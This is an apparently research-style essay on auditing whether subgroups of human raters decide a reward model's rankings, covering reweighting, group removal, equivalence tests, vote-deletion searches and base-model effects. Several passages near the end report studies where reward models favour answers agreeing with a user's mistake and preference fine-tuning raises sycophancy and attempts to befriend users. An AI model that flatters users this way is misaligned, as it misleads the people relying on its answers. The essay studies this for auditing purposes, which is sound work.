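Whether the weights matter should depend on how the raters overlap. If two people rate the same pair of answers and disagree, no model can fit both ratings, so the weights still determine the score gap between the answers. In PRISM, where no two people rated the same prompt, a large enough reward model could in principle fit nearly every comparison, whatever the weights. This is less likely in Community Alignment, where raters shared prompts.

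An experiment by Eckman and colleagues fits this reasoning, though they didn't design it to test it. They simulated a population in which half the people call tweets offensive more readily than the other half, and trained a language model on pools where the readier half supplied only a third of the labels. Each tweet had at least nine labels, which often conflicted. The model's predicted probabilities moved away from the true rates, and including the underrepresented labels twice brought the error back to about the level of a representative pool. The F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls, hardly changed, so an auditor relying on it would have missed most of the effect. The correction didn't help on the full set of tweets when the task was to detect hate speech, which was much rarer than offensive language.

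Reward models respond to weights, at least when the weights are chosen to have a large effect. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a small reward model on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They weighted each comparison separately and adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions on science, mathematics and coding questions. The loss on new questions of this kind fell from 0.663 to 0.557, where guessing gives 0.693. In another test, they adjusted the weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models as human voters had. For language models held out of training, the median rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

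The researchers stopped training early, when weights should still matter, and searched for the most useful weight for each comparison. Doubling the weight of everyone over 55 is a much cruder change and could easily have less effect. The study shows that reward models can respond to weights, but an auditor still has to check whether the model at hand does. One way is to give a group a very large weight and see whether the model gets better at predicting that group's held-out choices. If it doesn't, the auditor can conclude little from the rankings staying the same.

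### Nearly unanimous votes

Small changes in weight can have surprisingly large effects when the raters almost all agree. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, proved that Bradley-Terry predictions are most sensitive when other preferences are close to 0 or 1. Score gaps add up, so

gap(A, B) = gap(A, C) + gap(C, B).

In their example, the data give A a 99% chance of beating C, and C a 2% chance of beating B. The two gaps are 4.60 and −3.89, so A leads B by 0.70 and has a 67% chance of winning. Now suppose the trained model is off by about one percentage point on the first pair. If it learns 99.99% instead of 99%, A's chance against B rises to 99.5%. If it learns 98.01%, the chance falls to 50%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the higher figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

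The same thing can happen when an auditor changes the weights. Suppose 1,000 raters compare answer A with C and answer B with C, but nobody compares A with B. A beats C by 990 to 10, and B beats C by 980 to 20. One group of 100 raters includes all ten people who prefer C to A, and otherwise votes like everyone else. When that group's weight passes 2.25, which raises its share of the data from 10% to more than 20%, its ten votes for C over A are enough to move B ahead of A.

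This result is about the formula, and regularization or early stopping may keep a real model's scores from becoming so extreme. But lopsided votes don't guarantee that a ranking would hold under different weights. The pairs most worth checking are those whose order depends on the difference between two large gaps.

### A test or a training policy

A reweighting audit shows which rankings depend on the weights, but not which weights are right. If B takes the lead when groups are weighted equally, the ranking is sensitive to the weights, though the developer may still have good reasons to count every rater equally. Training the released model with new weights is a policy choice that someone has to defend.

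Sana and colleagues tested such a policy by calculating a lottery over panels like the one described above and weighting each rater by their chance of being picked. They then fine-tuned language models with DPO and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judge the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The model trained with the rater weights beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. A model trained only on one panel drawn from the lottery won 61.8% of the time.

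Averaged over many panels, the panel's loss equals the weighted loss, so the difference between 52% and 62% is odd. The weights may have affected the network less than selecting people did. But the panel supplied only a tenth as many comparisons, and the researchers kept the number of training steps the same, so the panel model saw each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When they shortened its training, the panel model still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. They also trained it on only one panel, and a different panel might have produced a better or worse model.

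Earlier work on other kinds of models suggests that weighting is a weak substitute for collecting the right data. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) found that giving underrepresented groups more weight can help, but that the composition of the dataset affected performance more consistently. It also proved that a different mix of groups in the data, with weights adjusted to match, can estimate the same weighted loss with less noise, unless the original weights already suit how much the loss varies within each group. If changing a small group's weight flips many rankings, recruiting more of its members is probably better than giving more weight to the few already there.

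Another policy is to optimize for the worst-served group, which Rolf and colleagues describe as group distributionally robust optimization. The developer minimizes the highest average loss of any group instead of fixing the weights in advance. In the three-group example, group 3 is worst served if A has any lead, and group 1 is worst served if B does, so the highest loss is smallest when the gap is exactly zero. Every group then has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. Many sets of weights produce this tie, including 60% for group 1, 40% for group 3 and nothing for group 2. No group does very badly by this measure, but the model no longer ranks the two answers, and in a real system retraining noise would determine which one users see.

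## Can an audit show that no subgroup decides the rankings?

Taken literally, the claim that no subgroup of raters decides the rankings is false for any pair of answers on which raters disagreed. The people who voted for the higher-ranked answer are a group, and without them the other answer wins every vote. The claim is false even if an auditor removes each group in the demographic records in turn, retrains the reward model each time and never sees a ranking flip. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out a similar problem with fairness audits, where anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

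Auditors therefore have to specify which groups the claim covers. Even then, the claim is a universal negative that depends on three premises: the list includes the groups that matter, the tests can detect an effect large enough to matter, and the tested rankings represent the ones the model will make in use.

### Counting the groups

If a dataset records five attributes with three levels each, a group can be defined by fixing each attribute at one level or leaving it open. That gives 4⁵ combinations, or 1,023 groups after excluding the one that leaves every attribute open and so includes everyone. Here is how many raters each group would contain if 1,500 raters, the number in PRISM, were spread evenly.

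| Attributes fixed | Groups | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 500 |
| 2 | 90 | 167 |
| 3 | 270 | 56 |
| 4 | 405 | 19 |
| 5 | 243 | 6 |

Nearly two thirds of the groups have fewer than 20 raters, and in a real pool many would be empty. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers ethnicity, nationality and four other attributes. That count includes only groups defined by all six attributes.

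An auditor can't skip the narrow groups just because the broad ones look harmless. Kearns and colleagues show why with a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. An audit of broad groups can miss a narrow group's influence in the same way. In this invented example, A leads by 510 votes to 490.

| Raters | For A | For B | Result without them |
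|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 150 | 100 | B leads 390 to 360 |
| Younger women | 105 | 145 | A leads 405 to 345 |
| Older men | 105 | 145 | A leads 405 to 345 |
| Older women | 150 | 100 | B leads 390 to 360 |

Removing all the men, all the women, all the younger raters or all the older ones leaves A ahead by 255 to 245. Audits by sex and by age would therefore find no pivotal group, even though younger men and older women are each pivotal.

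Some influential groups don't correspond to any single combination. Groups P and Q, described earlier, were pivotal only together. The 243 narrowest groups can be joined into about 10⁷³ different groups, so nobody can test them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier's fairness for every group in a rich family is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) offers an efficient method for a restricted version of the problem and proves strong limits on extending it. These fairness audits need only the decisions of one finished classifier, but an audit of influence also requires working out what the model would have been without each group.

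### Finding no effect is weak evidence

If an auditor tests 1,023 groups at the usual 5% threshold and none has any effect, about 51 will look influential by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so an effect has to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero to count, instead of about 2. In the earlier example of retraining noise, five runs of each kind gave a standard error of 0.126, so an effect would have to be at least about 0.51 from zero. The auditor would probably detect group 1's effect of −0.794 but would usually miss the effects of group 2 (0.190) and group 3 (0.314).

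Guarding against false alarms therefore makes it easier to miss real effects, which is the worse mistake for someone who wants to say that no group matters. When Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, flag groups that a model may treat badly, they limit the expected share of false flags. But to certify groups as well treated, they calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. Their first formula gave useless bounds for all but the largest groups. A rescaled version worked for many smaller groups but loosened the bounds for the largest.

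Even without a correction, a test of group 2's effect with five runs of each kind would reach significance only about a third of the time. The other two thirds of such audits would report no significant effect, and a careless reader would conclude that group 2 has no effect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect.

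An audit's design can also treat failure to detect a disparity as evidence that none exists. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model by checking whether the confidence intervals for its group disparities contain zero. Small samples produce wide intervals, which usually contain zero, so a model can pass more easily when the audit has less data.

### Setting a margin in advance

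In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that a group's effect is large enough to matter. The auditor first sets a margin m, the smallest effect that would matter, as Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests*. The auditor has to set it before seeing the results, since any group passes if the margin is wide enough. The auditor then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the effect is m or more and that it is −m or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m.

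Halsey illustrates this with invented heart rates for red deer that are walking or rutting, where a difference of less than 10 beats a minute doesn't matter. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which is not significant. In one version of the example, the two one-sided tests give p = 0.003 and p = 0.01, so the difference is too small to matter. In another, the second test gives p = 0.437, so the data don't show whether the difference matters. Many researchers would report "no difference" in both versions.

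For a reward model, suppose the margin is a change of 0.1 in the score gap and the gap's standard deviation between seeds is 0.2. With five runs of each kind, the 90% interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate, so no group could pass. To give a group with no effect an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs

R = 2 × 0.2² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

runs with the group and as many without it. That is 69 of each for a margin of 0.1. If the margin is 0.040, A's whole lead over B in the main example, it is 429. Matching the seeds could reduce these numbers, but showing that a group can't flip a near-tie will usually take more runs than anyone wants to pay for.

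An equivalence audit needs no correction for testing many groups. If a group's true effect exceeds the margin, the audit can wrongly clear the whole list only if that group passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But every group has to pass, and if 1,023 harmless groups each had a 99% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all of them would pass about once in 30,000 audits. A short list of groups chosen in advance is much more likely to produce a definite answer.

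A margin on extra flips is a better test of the whole model than a margin on a single score gap. Extra flips are the share of test pairs whose ranking flips when the group is removed, minus the share that flip in the random-removal control. The auditor should set this margin separately for each subject, because an overall margin of 2% on 5,000 test pairs would allow 100 extra flips, which could include every pair about fasting.

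Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for counting flipped preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on HH after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels flipped 11% of the models' preferences but lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Retraining noise may have caused some of those flips, but an audit that tolerated a one-point change in accuracy would have missed all of them.

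More training runs can show whether ten particular raters changed this particular model, but not how well the model would serve other people like them. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests for this. The "optimist" assumes that the model is good enough for every group unless the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" assumes the opposite. If the standard is 70% accuracy and a group supplies ten independent comparisons, the model passes the optimist's test with five correct predictions but needs nine to pass the pessimist's. These figures come from the paper's formulas, which are only approximate for such small numbers. Anyone claiming that no group fares badly should use the pessimist's test and accept that the model will fail it for most small groups because there is too little data.

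### A few members can matter when the whole group doesn't

Testing whole groups also misses influential subgroups within them. In the main example of three groups, A leads B by 510 to 490, and deleting any 21 of A's votes puts B ahead by 490 to 489. All 21 can come from group 3, which cast 40 votes for A and 160 for B. Removing about a tenth of group 3 can therefore put B ahead, even though removing the whole group increases A's lead.

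A narrower audit could find those 21 people if they share a recorded attribute, such as living in a rural area. Otherwise, they won't appear as a group in any demographic breakdown, and the auditor has to search directly for the small set of raters whose removal changes the rankings most.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) developed such a search for economics. In a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households, dropping 15 of them produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues applied the method to public rankings of language models. These rankings use the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but give each language model a single score instead of scoring each answer.

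Testing every possible deletion is infeasible, since there are 1.65 billion ways to delete just two of 57,477 votes. The researchers instead fitted the ranking once and used influence functions to estimate how much each vote supported the leader over a close rival. They deleted the votes that supported the leader most, up to a fixed limit, and then refitted the ranking exactly. They reported a change only if the refit confirmed it, so the method can't report a false change in the ranking it tests. For about 50,000 votes, it took less than three minutes on a laptop.

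| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, deleting two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model. Random deletions had far less effect, and the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials that each dropped 1% of the votes, about 575.

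Allowing for statistical uncertainty helped only somewhat. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can tie, but deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, most of them graduate students. That is plausible, but MT-bench also ranks only six models, which may be further apart. Unseating Chatbot Arena's leader took two deletions, but it took 38 after the researchers removed all of the second-placed model's games.

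The method can also miss fragile rankings because votes can hide each other's influence, as groups P and Q did. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports that many fast searches miss sets of points that mask each other, even in a linear regression with one explanatory variable. The only method that passed all the paper's tests repeatedly removes the most influential point, refits the model and recalculates every remaining point's effect.

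A later study shows how much the result can depend on the search. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi needed 179 deletions to change first place in WebDev Arena, ten times as many as in the table. The two teams may have treated ties differently, which would make their rankings slightly different. Still, the number of deletions a search finds is only an upper limit on the smallest number that would work, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a ranking is safe.

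### From votes to raters

In an audit of raters, deleting whole raters makes more sense than deleting single votes, because a developer who recruited slightly differently would have gained or lost whole raters. Oyarhoseini and colleagues already estimate the effect of deleting all the games of one language model by adding up the influence of each game. The same sum works for all of one rater's comparisons.

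1. Before searching, set a limit on the share of raters and the share of comparisons to remove, such as 1% of each. Without the second limit, the search could simply pick the most prolific raters.
2. For each test pair, add up every rater's influence on the score gap.
3. Remove the raters who support the leading answer most, updating the estimates along the way, until they predict a flip or the limit is reached.
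4. Retrain several times without those raters, using new seeds, and check whether the ranking really flips.

Running the search separately within each group would find cases like the 21 members of group 3. The auditor can then look at what traits the selected raters share. But any 15 people have something in common, so the auditor should test any pattern on other pairs of answers before reporting it.

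The method gives much less certain results for a neural reward model than for a leaderboard. Refitting a leaderboard takes seconds and always gives the same scores, so one refit settles whether a deletion changes the ranking. Retraining a reward model takes far longer, and the scores vary between runs, so a single flip on a close pair is weak evidence that the deletion caused it. The influence estimates are also less reliable. The mismatch between Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's two lists of helpful comparisons suggests that a search could miss influential raters because of how it calculates influence.

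A search for influential subgroups also tends to select those whose influence is overestimated. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a text classifier's predictions. They used logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. On one dataset of tweets, using BERT features, their method proposed a set for 90% of the test examples, but retraining confirmed the flip for only 68%.

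A neural network's individual predictions may be as fragile as leaderboards. *Datamodels* (2022) estimated how many of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures someone would have to remove to make an image classifier get a particular test picture wrong. For about half of the test pictures, 250 or fewer were enough. The set to remove was different for each test picture, so this doesn't mean that a few training pictures controlled the whole classifier. Likewise, an auditor might find 15 pivotal raters for almost every test pair, but a different 15 each time.

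### Close rankings flip easily

Removing the 21 members of group 3 flips the ranking of A and B mainly because the vote was close, so it would be misleading to say that they decided it. Removing any 21 of A's 510 voters would have the same effect, and there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose them. A's 51% share has a standard error of 1.6 points, so if the auditor drew another 1,000 votes from the same population, B would lead about a quarter of the time.

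With a single pair of answers, the number of deletions needed to reverse the ranking is always A's lead plus one, so the search adds nothing to the vote count. The search becomes informative when votes on one pair affect the ranking of another. In the earlier example of nearly unanimous votes, A beat C by 990 to 10 and B beat C by 980 to 20. This put A ahead of B by 0.70, compared with 0.040 in the main example. Yet deleting 11 of C's 20 wins over B, or 0.6% of the votes, puts B ahead of A, while reversing the main example's ranking took 2.1%.

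Yang and colleagues found the same thing in real classifiers. Flipping a confident prediction generally required removing more training examples, but there were many exceptions. In one case, removing a single negative film review flipped the prediction for another review that used some of the same words. When removing a few raters can flip a ranking, the flip deserves more attention if the score gap was wide, because a near-tie can't explain it.

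An auditor should therefore report flips by the size of the score gap. Here is an invented audit of 2,000 test pairs.

| Score gap with everyone's data | Test pairs | Flips without the group | Flips after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 200 | 76 | 74 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 700 | 63 | 56 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 600 | 30 | 6 |
| Above 1 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 174 | 136 |

Among pairs with a score gap above 0.5, removing the group flips 35 and random removal flips six, so the group clearly affects some rankings that aren't close, even though the total flip rates, 8.7% and 6.8%, look similar. The gap bands need to suit the scale of the model's scores, and dividing each gap by its standard deviation across seeds would make different models easier to compare.

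The closeness of the training comparisons matters too. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the widest gaps. A group that disagrees with everyone else mainly on close comparisons may therefore have more influence than its overall rate of disagreement suggests.

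### Rankings outside the test

An auditor can check all 2,016 pairs on a leaderboard of 64 language models, but a reward model can rank any two answers to any prompt, so auditing it requires a sample. If an auditor tests 300 pairs drawn at random from the model's use and none flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that ranks a million pairs a day would have 10,000 flips a day.

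Even this bound holds only for pairs like those in the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that training comparisons don't fully determine a reward model's scores on other kinds of answers. A test set made from leftover training comparisons can therefore make the rankings look more settled than they are. The auditor should include answers from the current language model and draw a new sample when the product or its users change.

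An audit can also check whether rankings change when answers are reworded. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the better answer in a pair without changing its content, for example by altering its tone or length, and records whether the reward model still prefers it. An auditor could run the same test on models trained with and without a group's ratings. If removing the group reverses the model's preferences on the reworded pairs but not on the originals, the original test set understated the group's influence.

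### A claim that an audit can support

No audit can establish that no subgroup decides a reward model's rankings. The most it can support is a statement with limits on the groups, the rankings and the size of the effect. With invented numbers for the five-attribute dataset, such a statement might read:

> Before training, the auditors listed all 105 groups defined by one or two recorded attributes. They tested random pairs of answers from the assistant's use in October, counting only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Removing any one group reversed the rankings of at most 2 percentage points more of these pairs than removing the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen raters, as shown by an equivalence test for each group at the 5% level. For half of the pairs, the auditors also found a set of 30 or fewer of the 1,500 raters whose removal reverses that pair's ranking.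 Smaller sets may exist. The auditors did not test the 918 narrower groups, unions of groups, or groups defined by attributes missing from the records.

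## What influences does an audit of the ratings leave out?

All four audits compare reward models that differ only in which ratings they were trained on or how much weight those ratings had. The audits therefore can't measure the influence of anything the models share, however much it shaped the rankings. This includes the choice of raters, the instructions they were given, the answers they rated and the underlying language model.

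### Who got the chance to rate

PRISM's organizers hired English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, so changing the ratings cannot show what people who speak no English would have preferred. Commercial datasets are harder to judge because, according to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and who these people are remains an open question.

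Some people rate answers, but their ratings are left out of the final dataset. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets about how good arguments are, found three whose creators excluded raters for disagreeing with other raters. If most of the excluded raters came from one group, the remaining members' ratings would look more like everyone else's, and an audit would find that the group had little influence.

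An auditor can ask for the discarded ratings, add them back and retrain the reward model to see what changes. To test the effect of recruitment, the auditor needs a second panel, hired through a different channel, to judge the same pairs of answers. The auditor then trains one reward model on each panel's ratings and counts the pairs that the two models rank differently. As a control, the auditor makes the same comparison between models trained on ratings from two random halves of the original panel.

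### Who wrote the prompts and instructions

Deleting a group's ratings can also delete the prompts its members wrote, but people who never rate anything influence the prompts too. The organizers of PRISM asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that asking for controversy produced more prompts about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the open request produced more about recipes and travel. Of 22 topics, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation. Participants' backgrounds also mattered, though less consistently. For example, older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region did.

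The organizers also told the chatbots to limit their answers to 50 words. PRISM's ratings therefore contain little evidence about whether raters like long answers.

An auditor can test the effect of instructions by randomly assigning raters to different versions, having them judge the same pairs, and training a model on each group's choices. The earlier experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness instructions suggests that the differences could be large.

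It may also matter whether raters judge answers to their own prompts, as they did throughout PRISM. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this makes reward models more sycophantic, because a rater who wrote a mistaken belief into a prompt will tend to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but an auditor could do so by having other people judge the same answers.

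### Which answers were on offer

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers picked the answers to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal freedom versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country.

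The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences. Raters usually see at most four answers at once. When the models wrote sets of four, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasized security.

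A further experiment shows why this matters for an audit. Zhang and colleagues replaced PRISM's raters with an AI judge that always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. Language models fine-tuned on these choices hardly moved towards the value, beating the original model only about half the time. The researchers then had a single model write four answers representing diverse values for each prompt, and repeated the experiment with those answers. This time, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time.

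So even raters who all want the same thing may have almost no effect if the answers barely differ in that respect. These experiments tuned language models directly, and a reward model might respond somewhat differently. An audit would correctly find that such a group had little influence, but that wouldn't mean its members were happy with the rankings. To check, auditors can write more varied answers to a sample of the prompts, have each group compare them, and see which rankings flip when the new comparisons are added to the training data.

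### What the base model had already learned

A reward model starts from a base model, a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst.

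Psychologists distinguish words about individual achievement, such as "success", from words about relationships, such as "love". As answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

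The ten models had not all learned from the same preference data, so the researchers trained their own pairs, each with one Llama-based and one Gemma-based model, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data helped, but mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000. At that point, models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama-based and Gemma-based models.

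One-word answers are an unusual test, and these are only two of many kinds of value. Still, PRISM has far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on PRISM alone would probably keep many of its base model's values. The base model can also affect how a reward model scores style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models score text generated by their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even when the models are grouped by training data.

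The test is to fit the same ratings on a second base model, with and without the group. Here is an invented result for the score gap between A and B:

| Base model | Everyone's ratings | Without the group | Leave-group-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Second | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

An audit on either base model would correctly find that the group isn't pivotal, but it wouldn't show that the choice of base model decides the ranking. Score scales can differ between base models, so comparing rankings is safer than comparing the sizes of the gaps.

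### Attributes that the records miss

An auditor can group raters only by the information collected about them. PRISM's participants described their own ethnicity and religion, which the researchers sorted into broader categories, and they could decline to answer any demographic question. The demographic questions didn't cover political ideology. Such omissions are common in related fields. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half come with no information about who labeled them, and only three include the labelers' political leanings.

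Grouping raters by a stand-in for the attribute that matters can hide most of its effect. Suppose half the raters are conservatives, 80% of whom prefer A, and half are liberals, 35% of whom do. The records show only which of two equally large regions each rater lives in. One region is 60% conservative and the other 40%, so A gets 62% of the vote in the first and 53% in the second. The gap between the regions is nine points, while the gap between conservatives and liberals is 45. Removing either region leaves A ahead, but removing the conservatives would put B well ahead.

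Auditors can fill in missing information about raters by contacting them again and asking. *PRISM-X* re-recruited 530 of PRISM's participants after two years, which shows that this is possible, though the people who return may differ from those who don't. Raters who declined to answer need their own group in the audit. Otherwise their comparisons stay in the training data in every run, and the audit never measures their effect.

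### Ratings that change by themselves

Even if the records are perfect, a group's ratings might not express anything its members would stand by a week later. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

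An analysis of PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, found that when two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since two scores near 100 can't be far apart. Dropping the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

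Besides these measurements, Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting ratings into four types, ranging from no opinion to a genuine preference, and handling each type differently. They leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

A person's scores can drift without changing which answer they prefer, so repeated comparisons are closer to what a reward model learns from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favored the same answer in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where their first preference had been slight, and in 74% of cases where it had been strong. The sample is tiny, but *PRISM-X* also found inconsistent preferences. When returning participants rated and ranked four chatbots in the same sitting, the two methods agreed on the favorite only 69% of the time, although 92% of participants still agreed with the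 description of how AI should behave that they had given two years earlier.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a more systematic kind of instability, in which raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have a plan for testing this but no data on raters, so their numbers are illustrative. If a fifth of ratings came from stressed raters, and stress made a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win, an even vote would become 53 to 47 and the score gap would shift by 0.12. The evidence that rating work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material.

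Either kind of instability can look like group influence. Suppose 800 raters prefer A by 480 to 320, and a group of another 200 answers at random and splits evenly. The score gap is 0.323 with the group and 0.405 without it, so the group appears in the audit to have helped B, even though nobody in it had a preference. In PluriHarms, demographics and ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it less likely that random answers cluster in one group, but this is a single dataset with 100 raters.

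Working conditions are harder to rule out. If everyone from one country works for the same contractor and gets the most distressing prompts, a preference for comforting answers will look like a national trait. Hiring more people from that contractor wouldn't help much. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Even a perfectly precise estimate would combine the country's effect with the contractor's.

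The auditor can have the group judge a sample of pairs twice, train a model on each round, and see whether the group's effect appears in both models. If the data includes timestamps and rater identifiers, the auditor can also check whether a rater's choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. Randomly assigning prompts to raters in advance would be better than either check.

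### What reaches the final model

Training a language model against the reward model's scores can greatly enlarge a group's effect or make it disappear. Shapira and colleagues work out why. Take some behavior, such as flattering the user, and let p be the share of the language model's answers that show it before training. Under the standard RLHF objective, ideal training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

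Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the flattering answers, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all answers. β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The exponential grows so fast that a few very high scores can outweigh all the rest.

In an invented example, half of a model's answers flatter the user, and every other answer scores 0.5. Including one group's ratings raises the score of one flattering answer in ten from 0 to 3 and leaves the rest at 0. The average score for flattering answers rises by only 0.3, so it stays below the 0.5 average for the other answers.

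| β | Flattering answers after training, with the group's ratings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 26.9% |

Light training reduces flattery in both cases, as you would expect from the average scores alone. But with β at 2, the group's ratings determine whether the model flatters most of the time or mostly doesn't.

The effect can also be small or absent. If the language model flattered in only 0.1% of its answers before training, the final shares with β at 2 would be 1.5% and 0.04%, because there are so few flattering answers for training to favor. And if a system returns the highest-scoring of several answers, users see the same answer when a group's ratings raise the score of the one that already ranks first from 3 to 5.

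Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the final answer more likely to repeat the mistake, while on the rest it made this less likely. The study didn't compare groups of raters.

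*PRISM-X* shows some effects that can appear in a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on PRISM's preferences, without a separate reward model, and had GPT-5.4 grade its conversations on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and attempts to befriend the user by 0.63. It also made opening answers 71 characters longer, although answers in the training data had a limit of 50 words.

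To learn what one group contributed to changes like these, an auditor has to train two language models, one against a reward model that includes the group's ratings and one against a reward model that omits them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a suitable design for a related question, keeping the prompts and training settings fixed so that the training data differ only in the answers the reward model selected. The auditor should repeat the training with several seeds and several values of β, and measure how often each behavior appears in newly written answers before and after training, because the scores alone can't show whether a small difference will grow.

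## What does each audit cost to run?

An audit that retrains the reward model uses more compute the more often it retrains. Suppose a dataset's raters fall into eight equal, non-overlapping groups, and the auditor trains every model with five random seeds.

- Removal requires models trained on everyone's comparisons, models trained without each group, and a random control of the same size for each group. That makes 5 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 85 models.
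- Exact Shapley values require a model for each of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 coalitions with any data, or 255 × 5 = 1,275 models.
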